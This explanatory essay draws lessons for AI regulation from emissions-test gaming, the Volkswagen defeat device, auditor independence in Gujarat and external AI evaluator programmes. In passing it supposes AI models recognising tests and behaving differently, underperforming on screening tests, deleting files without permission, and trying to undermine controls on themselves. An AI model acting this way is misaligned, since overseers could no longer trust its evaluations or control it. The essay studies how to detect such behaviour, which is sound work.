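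An economic model by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles supports requiring approval for only some AI systems. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), the model assumes that the more an AI system differs from existing ones, the harder its harms are to predict. Testing every system would be wasteful, and Rebelo compares it to running a new clinical trial because a company changed the colour of an aspirin. In the model, the best policy lets the regulator exempt systems similar to existing ones and makes developers liable for some of the damage their systems cause, which gives them a reason to withdraw harmful products.

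The model covers only one country. AI systems are also much harder to withdraw than drugs. When troglitazone proved dangerous, its manufacturer could stop selling it and pharmacies could clear their shelves. A developer that has published an AI model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

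## Vehicle emissions tests

For decades, European carmakers only had to show what a car emitted during 20 minutes in a laboratory, whereas a drug trial measures what happens to patients. The official emissions figures improved much faster than emissions on the road. Outsiders could prove this because they could measure the same gases in the laboratory and on the road.

### A test that everyone knew in advance

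Before a company can sell a new car model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. For the emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Until 2017 that sequence was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019).

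A fixed test cycle lets different laboratories get the same result, so buyers and officials can compare cars fairly. But engineers who know every second of a test can design for it. Systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, for example, saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Air conditioning stayed off during the test, so making it more efficient did not improve a car's official result.

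Carmakers had more reason to optimise for laboratory tests after 2009, when the EU set binding limits on the average CO₂ emissions of each company's new cars. The 2015 target was an industry-wide average of 130 grams per kilometre, and regulators used the laboratory figures to judge whether each company had met its share.

Much of the optimisation was legal. The laboratory sets the rollers' resistance to match how much air and friction slow the car on a real road, which carmakers measured themselves on test tracks. If they used a car with low-resistance tyres and perfectly aligned wheels, the rollers were set to a lower resistance and the engine burned less fuel throughout the test. TNO (2012), a Dutch research institute, also noted that carmakers could charge the battery beforehand so that the engine did not have to charge it during the test. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, adds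 in *Common ways carmakers manipulate tests for CO2 emissions and fuel economy* that carmakers could push the brake pads back so that they did not rub, and could declare a CO₂ figure up to 4 percent below the measured one.

These savings are individually small, but they compound. Five changes that each cut emissions by 4 percent would together cut them by about 18 percent, and a car on the road without those changes would emit 23 percent more than its official figure.

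### The growing gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, has tracked the difference between cars' official and real CO₂ emissions since 2012. One report in its series, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), combined data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, mostly from drivers' websites and company fuel cards. On average, cars from 2001 emitted 8 percent more on the road than in the official test, and cars from 2017 emitted 39 percent more. Official emissions fell by 30 percent over that period, but real emissions fell by only about 10 percent.

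Bad driving cannot explain the trend, because driving would have had to get much worse every year. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new version of a model and had a new test to prepare for. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that carmakers' road-resistance figures accounted for more than a third of the gap, and laboratory tolerances for more than half.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had already met that year's target, and they may have become more cautious under public scrutiny or run out of ways to optimise. Sales of diesel cars, which had larger gaps, also fell.

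### Who gained and who lost

By 2017 the gap meant that a typical driver spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* that car buyers probably still gained overall from the gaming.

Suppose meeting a strict CO₂ limit honestly adds €1,500 to the price of a car and saves €1,000 of fuel over its life. If the carmaker games the test instead and passes on the whole €1,500 saving, the buyer is €500 better off. False figures also lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, but if that costs the average buyer €50, they still gain €450.

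These numbers are invented, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations the effect on prices was often about ten times as large as the cost of bad choices. The result depends on companies passing their savings on to customers. It also leaves out the harm from climate change when emissions don't fall, which the policy was mainly meant to prevent. Governments that taxed cars by their official emissions also lost money, about €10 billion across 11 European countries in 2016 alone.

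Honest carmakers were also at a disadvantage. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that a CO₂ policy roughly triples the gain from gaming for a company whose rivals are all honest. A regulator who raises the stakes of a test therefore needs to check it more carefully.

### Software that recognised the test

Pushing back the brake pads makes a test car unrepresentative, but the engine still runs as it would on the road. A **defeat device** bypasses or disables part of a car's pollution controls. The best-known ones are software that detects a test and runs the controls fully only during the test. American and EU law both ban defeat devices.

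Defeat devices were decades old when Volkswagen's scandal broke. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had accused Volkswagen of using one in 1973. In 1998 seven makers of diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with American authorities over software that saved fuel on the highway but increased pollution. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose some of these devices, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*.

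Volkswagen's software concealed excess emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs. Drivers can discover excess CO₂ from their fuel bills, because a car's CO₂ emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns. They have no similar way to notice excess NOx, so somebody had to measure it on the road.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

The ICCT wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean in real use, so that it could advise European governments. It asked the West Virginia team to study cars sold in the United States, which were a good test because NOx limits were stricter there than in Europe. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recalled that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

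The researchers put portable instruments in three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on five routes in California, including city streets, highways and a mountain road. They also drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle and back. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared the results with the legal limit of about 43 milligrams of NOx per kilometre:

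| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The laboratory results ruled out the simplest explanation, that the Volkswagens' pollution controls were broken. Cold starts, which usually increase NOx, could not explain the difference either, because the laboratory test included one and the road tests began with warm engines. The second Volkswagen met the limit on flat stretches of highway at a steady speed, so its pollution controls could work outside the laboratory.

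Thompson and colleagues found a large discrepancy and left regulators to find the cause. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

The team presented its results in San Diego in spring 2014, with EPA staff in the audience. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December to update their software, but CARB tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it gave a proper explanation.

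On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the truth to both agencies, according to a letter from CARB (2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the cars had a second engine setting meant only for certification tests. Because the details of the test were public, the software could easily recognise it from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice, which said that these inputs "precisely track" the official procedure.

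The EPA made the case public on 18 September and announced a week later that it would start screening for defeat devices. CARB tried its own new screening tests on cars with Volkswagen's larger diesel engines. In November the company admitted that all its American models with those engines had contained a defeat device since 2009.

Volkswagen installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide, including about 590,000 in the United States that emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties and claims. It also had to repair or remove most of the US cars, pay $2.9 billion into a fund to reduce NOx pollution and invest $2 billion in electric vehicles.

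### Why Europe did not act first

European officials had evidence of the problem before the Americans did. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. But according to Transport & Environment, the approval authorities that testified to a later European Parliament inquiry had not tested cars on the road or enforced the ban on defeat devices.

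After the scandal, authorities in several countries retested recent diesel models from many companies. Almost all exceeded the NOx limits on the road, some by more than ten times. Defeat devices were only part of the reason, since companies could also design pollution controls to work best in the narrow conditions of the official test.

By early 2019 no EU country had fined a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, though Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had paid €1.8 billion in Germany on other grounds. In the United States, regulators were able and willing to withhold approval from a major company's new models, and the contrast suggests that measurements alone achieve little.

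### A better laboratory cycle

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP), which has applied to all new cars since September 2018. The new cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with higher speeds and more changes of speed. The WLTP also accounts for optional equipment, and later rules correct for companies that exploit the test's tolerances.

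The new test brought the official figures much closer to real emissions. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used records from Spritmonitor, a website where German drivers log their fuel use. For cars registered in 2018, real CO2 emissions were 30 percent above the old test's figures but only about 8 percent above the new test's.

The new cycle's more realistic driving pattern may have mattered less than the stricter rules that came with it. When Transport & Environment paid for independent tests of three cars, the old and new cycles gave results only 2 percent apart on average, while the carmakers' official figures differed from the independent results by 19 percent. Three cars are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that honest testers could have got fairly good figures from the old cycle.

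The new test gave companies an opportunity to overstate their emissions. The EU planned to set later CO₂ targets as percentage cuts from each company's 2021 level, so a high figure in 2021 would make the later targets easier. Commission officials had been looking for figures that were too low, but in 2018 they found that carmakers were declaring emissions 4.5 percent higher than they had measured, on average, and in one case 15 percent higher. If a company's cars emit 100 grams per kilometre and it must cut this by 30 percent, declaring 104.5 grams would raise its target from 70 grams to about 73. The Commission decided to use the measured values as the starting point.

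### Testing on the road

For NOx, the EU added the Real Driving Emissions test, which uses portable instruments on public roads. The laboratory limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the road test allowed more, partly because portable instruments are less accurate. The Commission first proposed a road limit of 128 milligrams. After negotiations, the EU chose 168, more than double the laboratory limit, and lowered it to 114.4 for all new cars from 2021. Since 2023, newly approved models have had to stay within 88.

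Critics called the first margin far too generous, and the auditors agreed that a lower limit would have reduced pollution further. Even so, the road test cut pollution far more than the stricter laboratory limit had. Earlier diesel cars that met the 80-milligram limit in the laboratory had averaged about 450 milligrams on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test at 168 milligrams or less, mostly because companies fitted better exhaust treatment.

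The road test also has conditions, which exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C, so a company could design a car that is clean only within those limits. The EU therefore has authorities test cars already in use, sometimes outside the standard conditions, and lets independent groups run tests. Companies must also declare any software that changes how the pollution controls work. The European Court of Auditors warned that the cost might discourage independent groups from testing.

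Repairing older cars was less successful. Companies recalled more than 10 million vehicles in Europe, but the limited data suggest that this had little effect on NOx emissions.

### Fuel records from the cars

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to record how much fuel they use and how far they travel. Workshops and inspectors read the data if the owner agrees, and some cars send it wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues analysed about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. The sample wasn't random, but the cars' official emissions closely matched those of all new cars.

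| Cars registered in | Official test | Source of road data | Real CO₂ above official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEDC | Spritmonitor | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Spritmonitor | 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Spritmonitor | 12% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Cars' own records | 19% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids only | WLTP | Cars' own records | 401% |

The cars' own records show a larger gap than Spritmonitor's do, probably because they include more company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. The gap is slowly growing again in both sources.

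Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the official calculation overestimates how much people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 160 grams of CO₂ per kilometre on its engine and none on electricity. If the calculation assumes that 85 percent of driving is on electricity, the official figure is 24 grams. If the real share is 25 percent, the car emits 120 grams, five times as much. The error concerns how often people charge their cars, so improving the laboratory cycle would not fix it.

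The records clearly showed the error, and the EU has begun to correct it. According to Transport & Environment, a first change to the assumption took effect for some cars in 2025, and a second should follow in 2027 or 2028. But New Energy World reported in June 2026 that an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze further corrections. These corrections matter because plug-in hybrids made up 9 percent of new cars in Europe in 2025, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

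The Commission must also work out how to adjust carmakers' CO₂ results, starting in 2030, to reflect real emissions. Until then, a carmaker with a large gap between its official and real emissions faces no direct penalty for it. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars, excluding fully electric ones, fell by 16 percent, while their real emissions fell by 1 percent.

Euro 7, the EU's latest emissions standard, has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026. It largely keeps the previous exhaust limits but requires cars to send their fuel data wirelessly to the manufacturer, so researchers will get larger and more recent samples. Fully electric cars don't have to report their energy use yet.

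### Which parts carry over to AI

AI regulators could also compare test results with real use. Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission once in 10,000 tests, but once in 1,000 in a sample of customers' tasks with private details removed. The developer might have tuned the model to the test, the model might have detected the test, or customers might have given it different work. The regulator could demand an explanation without knowing the cause, as the American agencies did with Volkswagen.

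A researcher can test a released AI model through an ordinary customer account, much as the West Virginia team could test ordinary cars on public roads without Volkswagen's permission. Using an ordinary account matters because a company could give a known inspector a safer version of the model. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and the developer usually holds the records of real use. The EU obtained such records for cars by requiring manufacturers to hand over fuel data. It could require something similar of AI developers, though conversations are far more private than fuel use.

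However, emissions regulators had a single physical quantity to measure. An instrument measures NOx the same way in a laboratory and on a mountain road, and anyone can compare the result with the legal limit. There is no such instrument for dangerous advice or deception, so someone has to judge each of an AI's answers, and two competent people may disagree.

Volkswagen's excess emissions also appeared on every route, so the researchers needed only three cars and a small budget to find them. Finding rare AI failures would take far larger samples, both in testing and in real use. Monitoring real use is therefore most promising for AI failures that are common and easy to count.

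## Combining crude triggers, deeper tests and independent checks

A regulator can combine several kinds of evidence by using a crude trigger to choose which models to examine, evaluating those models thoroughly, and having someone independent check the results. How well this works depends on how many dangerous models each step misses and on whom the checkers work for.

### Screening in two stages

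Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new models are dangerous. A trigger flags nine of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 harmless ones, which gives

9 + (0.05 × 990) = 58.5

so about 58 models need a full evaluation. If the evaluation recognises 90 percent of the dangerous models it covers, the regulator finds 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 of the original ten, or 81 percent.

Evaluating all 1,000 models would find nine dangerous ones, but at $500,000 per evaluation it would cost $500 million, compared with about $29 million for the two stages. Each additional dangerous model found would cost roughly $520 million. This is poor value if a missed model typically does $10 million of damage, but good value if it does $1 billion.

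The full evaluation also removes most of the false alarms. If evaluators mistake 5 percent of the harmless models they test for dangerous ones, about three in four of the models they judge dangerous will actually be dangerous, compared with fewer than one in six of those the trigger flags. But the evaluation cannot catch dangerous models that fall below the trigger, because they never reach the evaluators. Even a perfect evaluation would therefore find only nine of the ten dangerous models.

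### Steering under the trigger

These figures assume that developers ignore the trigger when they design their models. But a developer can stay below a compute threshold by, for example, distilling a larger model. Suppose half the developers whose models would have crossed the threshold, dangerous and harmless alike, stay under it. The evaluators then test only 4.5 dangerous models on average and identify about four, or 40 percent of the original ten.

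The regulator might not notice, because the same share of flagged models would turn out to be dangerous. Its workload would halve, and officials could easily conclude that the industry had become safer.

One remedy is to add a second trigger that developers cannot avoid in the same way. Suppose the regulator also requires a quick automated test of every model below the compute threshold, and that this test catches 60 percent of the dangerous models in that group and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

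| | Nobody steers | Half steer | Half steer, quick test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models evaluated | 58 | 29 | 81 |
| Dangerous models evaluated | 9 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Dangerous models found | 8.1 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

The quick test recovers most of the loss but requires 52 more evaluations. Bank regulators added the output floor to their other limits for a similar reason. The second trigger would help much less if a developer could evade both triggers with the same method, or if models learned to underperform on the quick test.

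The regulator could instead evaluate a random 5 percent of the models below the trigger. This is a poor way to find dangerous models, since it would catch one only about once in every four rounds, but it would give developers who had deliberately kept their models below the trigger a reason to worry.

### When cheating does not pay

The economist Gary Becker popularised the usual way to analyse such worries in 1968. A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if

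p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating.

For a company with a global turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be €300 million. If the company would save €30 million by skipping the required tests, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 percent for the expected fine to outweigh the savings. If skipping them also lets it release a model before its rivals, raising the gain to €150 million, the chance has to exceed 50 percent.

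California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A single fine of that size would not deter a company that stood to gain $30 million from a violation, even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the company's losses, but nobody can predict by how much.

Random checks after release raise the chance of detection. Suppose the regulator examines one released model in ten each quarter, and each examination has an 80 percent chance of finding a violation. The chance of detection is then only 8 percent in any one quarter, but over two years it is

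1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49

or about 49 percent. The checks should come without warning and through ordinary accounts, so that the company can no more prepare for them than Volkswagen could for the on-road tests.

Few AI models stay in use for two years, though. If a developer replaces its model after one quarter, the chance of detection stays at 8 percent, and the penalty would have to be more than 12.5 times the gain. The regulator would therefore need developers to keep their retired models, and it would need the power to examine those models and impose fines for them later.

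Penalties also have limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts may refuse to impose a ruinous fine for a small breach, especially if the inspectors could have made a mistake. Deterrence works only on people who know they are breaking the rules. A larger fine will not make a company more careful if it honestly misjudges its own model, because it does not expect to be fined.

### Writing the argument down

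When a model reaches full evaluation, the regulator has to combine test results, bounds and proofs into one decision, and a safety case is one way to do this. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas platforms submit safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will give users usable help with a biological weapon less than once a year. Its safety case might have these steps:

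| Step | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer goes through a filter before the user sees it | Proof about the software that routes answers | Does not cover a stolen copy of the model |
| The model writes at most 50 dangerous answers a year | Model evaluation, plus an estimate of how many people will try | The number of people is partly a guess |
| The filter misses at most 1 percent of dangerous answers | 300 tests without a miss, for 95 percent confidence | Attackers may use wordings unlike those in the tests |

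Together, the steps put the expected number of failures at no more than 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, which is within the limit. But if attackers find a kind of wording that the filter misses 10 percent of the time, the expected number rises to five a year. Even without such attackers, if each step has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent.

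Setting out the argument like this helps a regulator decide what evidence to ask for next. The proof is already the strongest evidence in the table, so improving it would achieve almost nothing. The developer should instead pay skilled people to attack the filter.

The main criticism of safety cases is that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned about this bias and wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

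The standard example of a flawed safety case comes from Britain's Royal Air Force. In 2006 one of its Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared this one had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" to change how people approached them.

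A regulator could get more from giving a second team the time and access to write the opposing case than from a new name, which seems a weak remedy. In the chatbot example, that team would try to defeat the filter and look for routes around it. It would need to be free to embarrass the developer, which is difficult if the developer is its client.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

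The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories over two years. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a new system and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors, but engineers took measurements there too, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

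Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

In response, the factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the ranking to a point where 58 percent of factories pollute more. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

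Because the researchers assigned factories to the new system at random, it almost certainly caused these changes. But they introduced its main parts together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. In terms of the deterrence condition, repeat measurements raised an auditor's chance of getting caught, while random assignment of auditors and central payment removed most of the gain from pleasing the factory. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

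### Auditors under the White House Accord

Leading AI companies are about to hire auditors much as Gujarat's factories used to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of them.

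In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

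In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) notes that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report.

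Illinois's audit law at least forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is not enough, because an auditor who reports problems can still lose next year's contract. A stronger system would have a public office assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

Copying the experiment exactly would be hard. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so even with random assignment an evaluator could expect to be assigned the same company again soon. Repeating a long hacking evaluation also costs far more than taking a second reading from a chimney, although a second team could cheaply regrade a sample of the recorded runs.

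The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A company that breaks its promise risks mainly its reputation, and only if outsiders find out. The Accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

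### What evaluators can see and publish

An evaluator's independence is of little use if they see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this work inside AI companies. Its point about timing is still correct.

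Anthropic has opened itself to outsiders more than any other AI company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

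A report from November shows how much outside researchers can learn from access to an AI company's staff and internal data. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

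METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and listed important evidence it could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence, though this is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, which avoids part of the problem in Gujarat. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to return. A regulator could help by receiving the full evidence in confidence, since regulators don't compete with Anthropic.

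OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot the company announced in November appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

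Each assessor has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the scoring. These are good questions, but a narrow scope can leave out the most serious problem, and six weeks is shorter than the gap between some of OpenAI's recent releases.

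Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without such an explanation, readers may take silence about a risk as reassurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord, but not Altman's earlier promise. If so, the Accord requires considerably less access than one of its signatories had already offered.

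### Regulating how companies manage risk

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. They could check whether a system meets a technical limit, such as a maximum failure rate, or whether the company has a sound process for finding and reducing risks. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum favour the second approach, known as management-based regulation.

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for regulators to fix the right limits in advance. For example, banning hiring software from using race as an input would not end discrimination, because the software could learn to use postcodes instead. Companies know their systems better than officials do, so the law should require them to identify possible harms, plan how to prevent them, monitor the results and keep revising the plan.

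They cite evidence that this has worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and food poisoning became less common after regulators required food producers to identify and control hazards in their own processes. They also suggest that outside review might have prevented the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car at night in Arizona in 2018. A reviewer might have asked the company for more tests in the dark. That is speculation, but it illustrates how a reviewer could find a gap that no official had thought to write a rule about.

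One objection is that companies end up setting their own standard, as large developers already do under the American state laws. Official approval did not stop German banks' risk models from understating risk. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that companies may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them, but auditing the process cannot fix a plan that accepts too much risk.

Their evidence is also more encouraging for pollution and food than for AI. Researchers could tell whether the plans had worked by counting pounds of chemicals or cases of illness. With AI, a company's plan may look successful simply because the disaster it was meant to prevent is rare.

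Coglianese and Crum accept that management rules and fixed limits can work together. They would keep an ordinary performance test for an AI braking system, and would consider requiring chatbots to offer a crisis line to users who ask how to harm themselves. A regulator could also set an acceptable rate for any other failure that testers can define and count, and let the company decide how to meet it. For harms that nobody can yet measure, the regulator would have to judge whether the company's own standard is strict enough, and reject the company's plan if it is not.
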